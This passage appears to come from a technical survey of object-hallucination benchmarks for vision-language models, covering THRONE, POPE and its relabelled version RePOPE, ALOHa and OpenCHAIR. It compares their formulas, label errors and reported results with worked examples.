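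F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The long output scores 0.79 and the short one 0.71. The published scores cover thousands of photographs and average over categories, but the trade-off is the same. CHAIR_i reverses the ranking because it penalises only the hallucinated cat, not omissions. Somebody who cannot see the picture may well prefer CHAIR_i's ranking here. Still, under THRONE's score a model can no longer come out ahead by mentioning almost nothing.

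Kaul and colleagues tested eleven models of similar size. LLaVA-Mistral had the highest precision, at 84.4%, with a recall of 64.2%. LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 56.4%.

THRONE also repeats the test with Objects365, which has 365 categories. With one outlier excluded, the models came in nearly the same order as on COCO, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But LLaVA-Mistral's precision fell to 57.8%, though some of that fall may be due to less familiar photographs or less complete labels rather than the longer list. COCO's 80 categories seem to rank models nearly as well as 365 do, but the choice of list and photographs greatly affects estimates of how often a model is wrong.

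### When a model denies what it wrote

A model's answer to a direct question about an object may not match its own description of the image. In an example from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall where there was none, but correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock in the image.

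They measured this on 500 COCO photographs by asking LLaVA-1.5 about each object CHAIR had flagged in its captions and deleting the objects it denied. CHAIR_s dropped by 13 points, to 36.0%, and CHAIR_i by 5 points, to 9.3%, so the model denied roughly two in five of the objects it had invented. They asked only about invented objects, so the experiment doesn't show how many real ones the model would have denied.

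In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each object it had mentioned in 500 of its own descriptions was in the image. It answered "No" about 10% of the time. In those cases, three object detectors used in combination tended to agree with the answer rather than the description. Sun and colleagues conclude that yes/no tests may underestimate how much a model hallucinates when it writes freely.

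A model can also hallucinate an object when asked about it directly but not when asked an open-ended question. Kaul and colleagues show a photograph of a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a car. LLaVA-1.5 did not mention a traffic light when they asked what was happening, but when they asked whether there was one, it said yes and placed the man near it.

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection, reporting that InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had said "no" to, and that MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned only 5 of 1,445. These figures are weak evidence that a model's answers and captions agree, because a caption names only a few objects and will leave out most absent ones however the model answers questions about them. Starting from the objects in the captions is more informative. InstructBLIP said "yes" to all 664 of those, but its captions were so short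 that they gave it few objects to contradict. MiniGPT-4 said "yes" to 961 of 1,034, so about 7% of the objects it had mentioned did not get a "yes". That is not far from the 10% that Sun and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5.

The two kinds of test can also disagree about which model is better. Across eleven models, Kaul and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.2 between THRONE and POPE. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, so this doesn't establish that the two are unrelated. Changes in a single model's scores are better evidence that the tests can disagree. Between LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5, F1 on POPE rose from 73.0% to 86.1%, while F0.5 on THRONE fell from 76.5% to 66.8%. Kaul and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before responding. Its THRONE score rose to 84.1% but its POPE score only to 86.7%, so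 a developer using POPE alone would have missed the earlier decline and most of the later improvement.

LLaVA-1.5 is much better at questions than at descriptions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its training, which included prompts that ask for answers in a fixed format. A model can learn to answer such questions well without changing how it writes a paragraph.

POPE's yes/no questions are a reasonable way to test how well a model answers questions about objects. Each answer is a single word that is right or wrong without any interpretation, and caption length can't distort the result. People also ask assistants whether something is in a picture, so the answers matter in their own right. These reasons don't justify using POPE to predict hallucination in captions.

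POPE also takes little compute to run because each version covers only six of the 80 categories per photograph. Kaul and colleagues built a version that covers all 80 categories on all 5,000 photographs. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7% on this version, and they conclude that POPE severely underestimates false "yes" answers.

Much of that fall comes from asking about more absent objects. Suppose a photograph contains three listed objects, and a model says "yes" to all three and to 2% of absent objects. If it is asked about three present and three absent objects, its precision is about 98%. The full list has 77 absent objects, so the model says "yes" to about 1.5 of them and its precision drops to 66%. The model is equally good at telling present from absent in both cases. The second figure is closer to what someone would experience if they went through the whole list.

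Other researchers have changed the form of the question. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) turns POPE into multiple choice, with the original object and three others whose labels differ from its own as the options. Lovenia and colleagues wrote open questions whose correct answer is "none" or "nobody", such as who is sitting on an empty bench. Each of the ten models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, got fewer than 10% of these right. That is far worse than InstructBLIP's results on POPE, and one likely reason is that models are prompted to name something when the question is open, rather than to choose between "yes" and "no".

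### Wrong labels and a low ceiling

POPE and THRONE treat COCO's labels as correct. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine POPE's 500 photographs. Of the questions POPE answers "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those it answers "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people behind glass. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

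Because of these errors, even a model that saw perfectly and answered by the corrected labels would lose points on the original POPE. Its F1 would be about 94% if its answers to all the ambiguous questions happened to agree with COCO, and about 84% if they all disagreed. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had average F1 scores from 85.7% to 90.1%, all within this range. Differences of a point or two between such scores are very weak evidence of which model sees better.

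With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. But the corrections do not make the test harder. Many of the models already answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a test with harder absent objects, such as DASH-B.

*SpecLook* (November 2026) shows how little room for improvement is left on POPE. It describes a method for deciding when a model should look more closely at part of an image. Of the answers its system gave after a single look, 234 were wrong by POPE's labels. The corrected labels make 137 of those right and drop 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors, about a quarter of the original count.

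COCO has other gaps that matter less here. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that a re-check of COCO's validation images raised the number of labelled people by 51.5% and of birds by 123.6%. Many of the additions are more people in a crowd or birds in a flock. POPE and THRONE check only whether a photograph contains at least one object of a given kind, so a missing label affects them only if no other object of that kind is labelled in the photograph.

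Some later work has adopted the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses them for the COCO third of POPE's extended version, which has 27,000 questions. The other two thirds use photographs from two question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, which Neuhaus and Hein did not re-examine. Li and colleagues had labelled those photographs with SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool. When they replaced COCO's human labels with SEEM's, the models' ranking stayed the same, but MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial version fell from 71.4% to 62.7%, which they attribute to SEEM's finer labels.

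## ALOHa: matching any named object to human captions

POPE and THRONE both keep a fixed list of categories. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) drops the list but keeps the human captions. A language model picks out the objects named in the caption being scored, and a program compares them with the objects people mentioned when they described the same picture. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better, the reverse of CHAIR.

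### From caption to list of objects

Petryk and colleagues blame CHAIR's narrowness mainly on its word matching, which can also mistake the adjective "orange" for a noun. ALOHa instead sends the caption to GPT-3.5 with instructions to list every object visible in the picture. The list has to include adjectives ("purple shirt"), name each object once, use the singular, and leave out things that can't be seen, such as sounds and emotions. ALOHa then makes a second list from the human captions in the same way. In a manual check, GPT-3.5 listed 98.63% of the objects in the captions, and 2.97% of the objects it listed were not in the text.

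An object detector called DETR adds the objects it finds in the photograph to the reference list. It was trained on COCO's categories, so the human captions are the list's only source for any other object.

ALOHa treats adjectives differently in human and model captions. If a human caption mentions a white shirt, ALOHa adds both "white shirt" and "shirt" to the reference list, so it doesn't penalise a model that writes only "shirt". If a model writes "purple shirt", ALOHa keeps the colour when it compares the phrase with the list.

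GPT-3.5 also writes "(possibly)" after any object the caption describes as uncertain. The program drops these objects from the model's list but keeps them on the reference list, so "possibly a frisbee" can't lower a caption's score. The annotators for Mickus and colleagues instead checked hedged claims. Dropping hedged objects is fair to a captioning system whose hedges reflect real uncertainty, but a model could avoid most penalties by writing "possibly" before every object.

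If a caption mentions "a fork or knife", the program makes one version of the list with the fork and another with the knife. It does the same for alternatives in the human captions, tries every combination, and keeps the best match, so the phrase scores well if either object is present. CHAIR has no such rule, and in one of the paper's examples it counted the table in "chair or table" as a hallucination.

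### Similarity and one-to-one matching

Next, the program uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to turn each object's name into a vector (a list of numbers). The similarity of two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which in practice lies between 0 and 1 for this model. This graded score can treat "wolf" as a smaller mistake than "potato" when the picture shows a dog, whereas CHAIR only marks each object as hallucinated or not.

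The Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, then pairs up the two lists. Each object in the output gets at most one partner from the references, no two objects share a partner, and the algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The scores for an object c and for the whole caption are:

ALOHa_o(c) = max over i, j of w_c(i, j)

ALOHa = min over all c in C of ALOHa_o(c)

C is the set of objects in the output. An "or" in a caption creates several versions of an object list, and i numbers the versions of the output's list while j numbers those of the references' list. The weight w_c(i, j) is the similarity between object c and its partner when the program pairs version i with version j. If no caption contains an "or", each list has only one version, and an object's score is its similarity to its partner. The output's score is that of its lowest-scoring object, because Petryk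 and colleagues hold that several correct objects should not make up for an invented one.

In the example of the boy and his guitar, the program has to match the six objects in the output with the five in the human caption. Suppose there are no detections and the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Output | boy | guitar | couch | dog | rug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| boy | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
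| couch | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| red guitar | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| lamp | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The highest total comes from pairing the boy, the couch and the dog with their exact matches and the red guitar with the guitar. That leaves only the rug to pair with either the cat or the lamp. The lamp is slightly closer to the rug, so the lamp scores 0.35 and the cat goes unscored. The caption's score is therefore 0.35.

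This result is reasonable because the score is low and the lowest-scoring object is the lamp, which CHAIR would have ignored. One-to-one matching also keeps the cat from getting credit for its similarity to a dog. If each object could match its closest reference, the cat would score 0.65, almost as much as the guitar.

But under the same rule, removing an error can lower a caption's score. Without the lamp, the method would match the cat to the rug, and the score would fall from 0.35 to 0.30. The score also doesn't reflect two of the caption's other mistakes. The human caption gives no colour for the guitar, so "brown guitar" would score about as well as "red guitar", and the method doesn't check whether the dog is beside the boy.

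COCO has five human captions per photograph, so a short output will rarely run out of reference objects to match as it does here. Long descriptions with few references are more of a problem. Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) show a case in *OVFact* where the only references were objects found by a detector, and the matching forced "sunglasses" to pair with "cell phone". They also object that ALOHa, like CHAIR, favours short captions, because good matches are more likely for a few objects than for many.

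### How the tests score a metric

One of the two measures Petryk and colleagues use is localisation accuracy, the share of captions containing a hallucination in which the metric correctly identifies a hallucinated object. ALOHa is counted as correct if the object it scores lowest is a hallucination, and CHAIR if at least one of the objects it flags is.

Average precision measures how well a metric separates captions with errors from captions without. Sort the captions from most to least suspect and flag them one at a time. If P_n and R_n are the precision and recall of the first n flags, then:

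AP = sum over n of (R_n − R_(n−1)) × P_n

If two of four captions are faulty and a metric ranks them first and third, its average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 83%. A metric that gave every caption the same score would get an average precision equal to the share of faulty captions, so that share is the baseline. (The paper's appendix also prints a formula that calculates something else, but the text beside it describes this standard method.)

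| Test | Measure | Baseline | CHAIR | ALOHa | RefCLIPScore |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HAT | Localisation accuracy | – | 6.70% | 20.30% | – |
| HAT | Average precision | 33.75% | 36.85% | 48.62% | 48.40% |
| FOIL | Localisation accuracy | – | 79.00% | 40.00% | – |
| FOIL | Average precision | 50.00% | 92.50% | 61.35% | 80.64% |
| nocaps-FOIL | Localisation accuracy | – | 14.42% | 45.17% | – |
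| nocaps-FOIL | Average precision | 50.00% | 58.33% | 69.52% | 81.31% |

RefCLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how well a whole caption fits both the picture and the human captions. It doesn't score individual words, so its localisation accuracy can't be measured.

### HAT: errors that models really made

HAT is a set of 490 captions that four captioning models wrote for COCO photographs, with 400 of them for testing. Petryk and colleagues first had crowd workers label the captions, but found the labels too poor and trained experts instead. The experts marked every word that the image did not support, including verbs and numbers. They also marked words that nobody could check, such as "smiling" for a child seen from behind.

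ALOHa's localisation accuracy is three times CHAIR's. The abstract describes this as identifying 13.6% more hallucinated objects, but 13.6 is the difference in percentage points. Only about 135 of the test captions contain an error, and ALOHa correctly located an error in about 27 of them, compared with about 9 for CHAIR. Both counts are low partly because many of HAT's errors are wrong verbs or positions, which a metric for objects can't find.

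CHAIR's average precision on HAT is only three points above the baseline, even though the photographs come from COCO. ALOHa does much better, but RefCLIPScore comes within a quarter of a point of it. Unlike RefCLIPScore, ALOHa also scores each object, so a developer can see which one looks wrong.

Most of the improvement over CHAIR seems to come from the language model. When Petryk and colleagues replaced similarity scores with exact matching, ALOHa's localisation accuracy fell only to 18.66% and its average precision to 47.27%. Removing the detections lowered them even less, to 19.55% and 48.40%. On this test, a much simpler metric that listed objects with a language model and then compared the words would have done nearly as well.

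### FOIL and nocaps-FOIL: errors made by swapping words

FOIL contains human captions of COCO photographs. Half of them have one object swapped for a similar one, such as a bus for a car. CHAIR easily outperforms ALOHa on FOIL because the swaps involve objects on CHAIR's list. The swaps are also hard for ALOHa to detect because the words "bus" and "car" have similar vectors.

To test objects beyond COCO, Petryk and colleagues built nocaps-FOIL from 2,500 nocaps photographs, each with a correct caption and an altered one. They made the altered caption by swapping a word for one of the 600 Open Images classes. The closest classes by Sentence-BERT similarity were often synonyms, so they used the tenth closest. The test is therefore not independent of ALOHa, which also uses Sentence-BERT-style vectors. It is hard to tell whether this helps or hurts ALOHa, since the replacements are close to the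 original words but never the closest.

ALOHa beats CHAIR on both measures here. The paper states that CHAIR is "unable to detect any hallucinations at all" on nocaps-FOIL, but its table shows CHAIR with a localisation accuracy of 14.42% and an average precision 8 points above the baseline. CHAIR's localisation accuracy was no higher on photographs of COCO objects (13.47%), probably because many of the replacement words were outside its list.

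ALOHa's reported overall localisation accuracy of 45.17% is lower than its accuracy in each of the three groups of photographs, which ranges from 47.30% to 48.84%. These figures are inconsistent if the three groups make up the whole set, though the difference is too small to affect the comparison with CHAIR.

The 45% score is also less impressive given that ALOHa always guesses by picking the lowest-scoring object, while CHAIR often flags nothing. The paper gives no random baseline, but if a caption of eleven or twelve words names three or four objects and one is wrong, a random pick would be right 25% to 33% of the time. ALOHa is also well behind RefCLIPScore at telling altered captions from correct ones.

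### Later comparisons

Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, retested ALOHa against a method that needs no human captions. Their method takes CLIP's score for how well a caption fits an image and works out which words pull the score down. With their larger version of CLIP, the results were:

| Test | Measure | ALOHa | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---:|---:|
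| HAT | Localisation accuracy | 20.3% | 34.8% |
| HAT | Average precision | 48.6% | 36.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL | Localisation accuracy | 45.2% | 71.6% |
| nocaps-FOIL | Average precision | 69.5% | 79.4% |

The CLIP method is better than ALOHa at finding the wrong word on both tests, though part of its lead on HAT may come from numbers and colours, which it can flag by themselves. But ALOHa is much better at telling which HAT captions contain an error, a task on which the CLIP method barely beats the baseline of about 34%. Nam and colleagues found that the CLIP method often raised false alarms over backgrounds and small objects, such as stairs or a distant house. For someone who wants to screen captions, ALOHa's advantage on HAT matters more than the results on nocaps-FOIL, because HAT's errors came from real captioning models rather than swapped words.

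Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, found a similar split on nocaps-FOIL. They hid words at random and checked whether the caption then fit the image better. Their best version located 60.3% of the errors, but its average precision was 65.7%, a little below ALOHa's. They also compared the methods on Rich-HF, a set of AI-generated images with marked errors in the prompts, but their figures for ALOHa are in the wrong columns. They list its F1 as 38.5%, which is impossible because F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall. Nam and colleagues report the same three numbers with 38.5% as the recall and 34.4% as the F1.

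ALOHa did worst in a comparison on long captions. Wysoczańska and colleagues showed people two models' captions for the same photograph and asked which was more precise. ALOHa, using detailed human captions as references, agreed with people's choices 48.6% of the time, which is close to chance. OVFact, which checks each object against the image with detection tools, agreed 72.1% of the time. The percentages for the six pairs of models are consistent with only 72 comparisons in total, which would give ALOHa's figure a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Even so, the result provides no evidence that ALOHa works on long captions.

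The same paper used ALOHa to select training captions, and models trained on them did no better than models trained on randomly selected captions. This is weaker evidence against ALOHa because the captions had no human references, so the metric had to rely on detections alone. Petryk and colleagues had already warned that, without references, ALOHa does worse than CLIPScore, the reference-free version of RefCLIPScore.

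### Thin references and the case for keeping them

ALOHa can recognise any object in the output, but it can confirm only what a person mentioned or DETR detected. In one HAT example, a model correctly described a cloudy sky, but none of the references mentioned it, so "cloudy sky" scored 0.45, lower than many real errors. This problem affects detailed captions more. *Describe Anything* (2025), which introduces a model for describing parts of an image, reports the same problem with another benchmark. The model often gave correct details of a person's gestures and expressions, which the benchmark marked as hallucinations because the reference caption left them out. Such scoring discourages detailed captions.

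Petryk and colleagues defend the use of reference captions, though they accept that the references have to cover the important contents of a picture. They argue that human captions record what people find salient, which the model behind a reference-free metric only approximates. They also argue that reference-based metrics often transfer better to new kinds of image, because reference-free ones often need training on human labels from the new domain.

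The argument from salience is a good reason to use human captions to judge whether a caption is useful, but a poor reason to use them to detect hallucination, because people may not mention a lamp that is in the room.

The argument about new domains is stronger. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) found that general-purpose models were poor at spotting hallucinations in captions of drone photographs, and had to train their own detectors on thousands of labelled examples. But the CLIP method of Nam and colleagues, without further training CLIP, located 74.8% of the caption errors for the nocaps-FOIL photographs least like COCO, compared with 48.8% for ALOHa. A reference-free metric may therefore work for unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs but not for an unfamiliar kind of photograph. For an unfamiliar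 kind of photograph, someone still has to write the reference captions before ALOHa can be used.

### Near neighbours

Two words can have similar vectors without describing the same thing. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, though no cat is a dog. In an example from Petryk and colleagues, a model wrote "electric guitar" for a picture of an acoustic one, and ALOHa gave the phrase a high score because the references mentioned a guitar. The caption as a whole scored low only because it contained three other invented objects.

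Adjectives cause the same problem. "Tall building" scored 0.59 against the reference "building" in two HAT captions. The description was correct in one, but the building in the other had a single storey, and the annotators had marked "tall" as an error. No threshold can separate two cases with the same score. Adding the plain noun to the reference list makes this worse, because it gives every wrong adjective a fairly close match.

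Correct words can also score low. Petryk and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 or less as a likely hallucination in some examples, but the metric has no fixed threshold. They note that Sentence-BERT was designed to compare sentences and may misjudge single words, and suggest that a model trained on word similarity would do better.

### A score that depends on the language model

ALOHa's results change with the model that lists the objects. Petryk and colleagues tried three on HAT.

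| Language model | Localisation accuracy | Average precision | Listed objects not in the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.30% | 48.62% | 2.97% |
| Claude Instant | 20.74% | 41.48% | 3.31% |
| Koala | 22.22% | 38.70% | 5.07% |

With Koala, an open model from 2023, average precision is less than two points above CHAIR's. The other two are commercial models that may change or disappear, and even an unchanged model may produce slightly different lists between runs.

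Better open models have made this easier to solve, as Petryk and colleagues expected. Wysoczańska and colleagues found that Gemma 2, which anyone can keep a copy of, extracted 97% of the objects that people had marked in two sets of long captions. Papers would still need to use the same model and prompt for their scores to be comparable.

ALOHa is also slow. Nam and colleagues measured 0.16 captions per second for ALOHa and 13.4 for CLIPScore, although the ALOHa paper described the metric as not much less efficient than CLIPScore. At the measured speeds, the 5,000 captions of nocaps-FOIL would take almost nine hours with ALOHa and about six minutes with CLIPScore.

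### ALOHa in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ALOHa, mostly where CHAIR's list doesn't fit. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, discuss it alongside CHAIR as a hallucination metric. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, trained models to write longer captions and used ALOHa to measure hallucination on datasets outside COCO. Because ALOHa does not penalise omissions, they also report recall, here the share of words in the human captions that the output contains.

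Basak and colleagues used both ALOHa and CHAIR to test a system that finds and rewrites errors in captions of drone photographs. After correction, CHAIR_i fell by 60.7% and CHAIR_s by 58.8%, but ALOHa improved by only 6.1%. These different figures may reflect the same change. Suppose a caption with an invented object scores 0.35 on ALOHa, a correct one scores 0.75, and 20 captions out of 100 contain an invented object. The average is 0.67. Correcting 12 of the 20 cuts the number of faulty captions by 60% but raises the average only to 0.72, an improvement of about 7%.

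## OpenCHAIR: making images whose contents are known

ALOHa can check any object that a caption names, but its record of a photograph is mostly what a few people chose to write about it. In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenCHAIR, a benchmark in which the captions come before the pictures. A language model wrote each caption and an image generator drew a picture from it, so that the caption could serve as the record of what the picture contains. The model being tested describes the generated pictures, and a judge model checks each object in the descriptions against the original captions.

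Generating images also helps when suitable photographs are scarce. To test a model on corkscrews, a researcher would normally have to find photographs of corkscrews and pay people to describe them, whereas an image generator can produce pictures of them on request. OpenCHAIR covers about 2,400 types of object, including wheelchairs, pearls and charcoal, compared with COCO's 80.

### From caption to picture

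Ben-Kish and colleagues began with COCO's human captions. They used a parser to pick out the nouns, then kept those that name concrete things, based on concreteness ratings for about 40,000 English words. Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, then rewrote the captions with different objects.

Many of the rewritten captions still described the same everyday things as COCO. Ben-Kish and colleagues therefore kept only captions that mentioned a rare object, meaning one whose frequency fell in the lowest tenth. They gave these captions as examples, ten at a time, to a smaller version of Llama-2, which wrote new captions in the same style. One describes an emerald on a rock in a cave, and another a dog in a wig and eyeglasses.

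Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, drew one picture for each caption. Its instructions listed things to avoid, such as unclear or deformed subjects. People then checked the image-caption pairs and removed the bad ones, about 3% of the total. Removing them made little difference to the results. Ben-Kish and colleagues used OpenCHAIR to measure how much MOCHa, a training method from the same paper, improved four captioning models. Leaving the bad pairs in changed the measured improvement by at most 0.4 percentage points.

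### One question for each object

To score a model's description, the program picks out the concrete nouns in the same way as before. For each one, it gives Llama-2 the original caption and asks whether an image with that caption contains the object. Llama-2 can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". If n_h is the number of objects that get a "no" and n_e the number that get a "yes", then:

OpenCHAIR rate = n_h / (n_h + n_e)

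A lower score is better, as with CHAIR_i. The program ignores objects that get any other answer. Ben-Kish and colleagues report that these make up fewer than 2% of the total.

Using a language model as the judge avoids some problems with both synonym lists and word similarity. In one of the paper's examples, the original caption describes a child playing the drums, and a model writes "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no error, because its synonym list puts "man" and "child" in the same category and doesn't include guitars. Llama-2 marks both the man and the guitar as hallucinations. A good judge model also classifies a boy as a person and distinguishes a cat from a dog, which ALOHa's similarity scores don't clearly separate.

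Suppose the human caption in the boy-and-guitar example had been one of these original captions: "A boy plays a guitar on a couch while a dog sleeps on a rug." The model's output names a boy, a couch, a guitar, a dog, a cat and a lamp. The judge should answer "yes" for the first four and "no" for the cat and the lamp, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. That is the true share of invented objects in the output, whereas CHAIR_i was 1/4. The program doesn't check "red" or "beside him" because they aren't objects.

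A judge that has read only the caption should be unsure about the lamp. If it answered "unsure", the program would drop the lamp and the rate would be 1/5. Llama-2 rarely gives this answer, which suggests that it usually treats anything the caption leaves out as absent.

OpenCHAIR also keeps two of CHAIR's weaknesses. The judge gets the name of an object without the sentence around it, so a description that correctly says there is no cat would be counted as hallucinating one. A model can also still lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects.

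OpenCHAIR also still relies on a word list. The code that Ben-Kish and colleagues released needs the file of concreteness ratings to run, because the ratings determine which nouns count as objects. The file is far less restrictive than a list of 80 categories, but the program still skips an invented object if its name has too low a rating.

The judge has 70 billion parameters, so Ben-Kish and colleagues also tried Llama-3 with 8 billion. They again measured how much MOCHa lowered the OpenCHAIR rate of four captioning models. The four improvements ranked in the same order with both judges, but their sizes sometimes differed. For BLIP-2, the improvement was 4.29% with the larger judge and 2.74% with the smaller one. A researcher could reasonably use the smaller judge to compare methods, as long as they use it for every method.

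### How large is it?

The February 2024 version of the paper describes 2,000 captions, each with one image, and 1,360 object types. The third version, from October 2024, gives about 5,000 captions and 2,400 object types. The abstract published that November calls the benchmark similar in size to CHAIR's, which fits the larger figure, since the COCO test set that the paper uses has 5,000 images. But later users report 2,000, including Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) in *AdaIAT*, who may have taken a sample or used a release that matches the earlier description.

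The scores also differ. BLIP-Large, a captioning model, had an OpenCHAIR rate of 16.4% in the February version and 19.2% in the October one. In the October version's comparison of MOCHa variants, the unmodified BLIP-Large scores 27.0%, although its BLEU, CIDEr and CHAIR scores are the same as in the main results. Changes to the dataset could explain the difference between versions, but probably not the difference within the October version. Until someone explains that, an OpenCHAIR rate is only useful for comparison with others in the same table.

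### What the human check found

Ben-Kish and colleagues also checked by hand whether OpenCHAIR and CHAIR classified individual objects correctly. For each metric, they examined 428 objects per model in captions from four models. OpenCHAIR's balanced accuracy was between 0.930 and 0.945, and CHAIR's between 0.774 and 0.899. The same figures appear in the February version, so the check probably predates the larger dataset.

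They call it surprising that a metric with a much wider vocabulary should also be more accurate, and they blame CHAIR's coarse synonym list. The survey by Chen and colleagues likewise describes the language model's matching as more flexible and accurate than the list. The detailed results are less flattering to OpenCHAIR. Added up over the four models, they are:

| | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---:|---:|
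| Absent objects named in the captions | 45 | 199 |
| Absent objects that the metric flagged | 31 (69%) | 197 (99%) |
| Present objects named in the captions | 1,667 | 1,513 |
| Present objects that the metric flagged | 8 (0.5%) | 167 (11%) |

OpenCHAIR caught almost every hallucination but also raised many false alarms. Of the 364 objects it flagged, 167 (46%) were in the picture. CHAIR has higher ordinary accuracy, with 98.7% of its decisions correct against OpenCHAIR's 90.1%. OpenCHAIR has higher balanced accuracy because it missed so few absent objects. Catching them is a sensible priority for a metric meant to find hallucinations, but the individual flags are unreliable.

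CHAIR's side of the comparison also rests on very few cases. Each model's captions mentioned only 8 to 15 objects from CHAIR's list that were absent from the images. For OFA-Large, CHAIR caught five of eight, and catching one more would have raised its balanced accuracy from 0.810 to 0.873. The pooled gap of 69% to 99% is too wide to attribute to chance. But CHAIR scored captions of COCO photographs and OpenCHAIR scored captions of its own generated pictures, so the check doesn't show how the two metrics would compare on the same captions.

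### Objects that the generator added

The false alarms occur because the caption is written first and specifies only part of the image, while the image generator has to fill the whole frame. Asked for a boy on a couch, it may well add a lamp, a window and some cushions. If a captioning model then correctly mentions the lamp, this counts as a hallucination because the original caption doesn't include one. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to how little a caption can say about a picture.

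OpenCHAIR also provides less information about each image than COCO does, with only a single caption of about one sentence. The caption is reliable about what the image was meant to contain, but much less reliable about what else is in it.

The generator can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the rug, in which case a model that guesses there is one gets credit. This seems rare, since only 2 of the 199 absent objects in the human check were wrongly counted as present.

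False alarms inflate OpenCHAIR's hallucination rate considerably. In the human check, it flagged 21.3% of the objects named, while people judged that 11.6% were absent. CHAIR came closer, flagging 2.3% of the listed objects when the true figure was 2.6%, because its few false alarms partly offset its misses.

Comparisons between models were more reliable. OpenCHAIR wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of the objects that were present for each of the four models, so it inflated all their rates by a similar amount and ranked them in the same order as the human judgements did. But all four models write short captions. If one model wrote much longer captions than another, OpenCHAIR could penalise it for accurate detail, as ALOHa does because its references are sparse.

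### An improvement confined to the list

OpenCHAIR's most useful result concerns TLC-A, an earlier method for reducing hallucination. A captioning model usually generates several candidate captions and outputs one. TLC-A re-ranks them by the model's confidence in the words for COCO's objects, so it acts only on objects that CHAIR can detect.

TLC-A needs a confidence threshold. Its developers recommended one at which at least 99% of the accepted objects are correct, but BLIP-Large could not reach that level without losing most of the objects it should have named. Ben-Kish and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best CHAIR scores on a separate set of COCO photographs. They then tested the method on two models:

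| Model | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | OpenCHAIR rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BLIP-Large | 2.3% | 3.5% | 19.2% |
| BLIP-Large with TLC-A | 1.9% | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with TLC-A | 1.3% | 2.0% | 17.0% |

TLC-A removed about a sixth of BLIP-Large's hallucinations and almost a quarter of BLIP-2's as measured by CHAIR_i, but none as measured by OpenCHAIR. Someone who saw only the CHAIR scores would conclude that TLC-A makes captions more reliable in general.

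False alarms alone can't explain why the OpenCHAIR rate stayed flat. If about 11% of BLIP-Large's correct mentions were false alarms, as in the human check, its true hallucination rate would be roughly 9%. Removing a sixth of those hallucinations would lower the OpenCHAIR rate by more than a point, to about 17.8%. Training can also lower the rate, as MOCHa did, to 18.3% for BLIP-Large and 16.6% for BLIP-2.

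The comparison still changes both the vocabulary and the pictures. TLC-A might be less effective on listed objects in generated pictures than in COCO photographs, particularly with a threshold chosen on COCO. The simpler explanation is that TLC-A applies only to the words for 80 kinds of object, so it does nothing about other hallucinated objects, such as a guitar. Scoring the listed and unlisted objects in OpenCHAIR separately would help show which explanation is right.

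The two metrics agree when a method makes captions obviously worse. LURE, which rewrites descriptions to remove errors, is designed for long descriptions, and it turned BLIP-Large's short captions into paragraphs. It added sushi, pasta, cucumbers and apples to a caption about a woman in a kitchen. CHAIR_i rose from 2.3% to 12.1%, and the OpenCHAIR rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8%.

### Generated pictures in place of photographs

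Even if the captions are complete, results on generated pictures may not apply to photographs. Ben-Kish and colleagues accept that captioning models may perform differently on synthetic images, but they found that OpenCHAIR's results correlated with other metrics and with human judgement.

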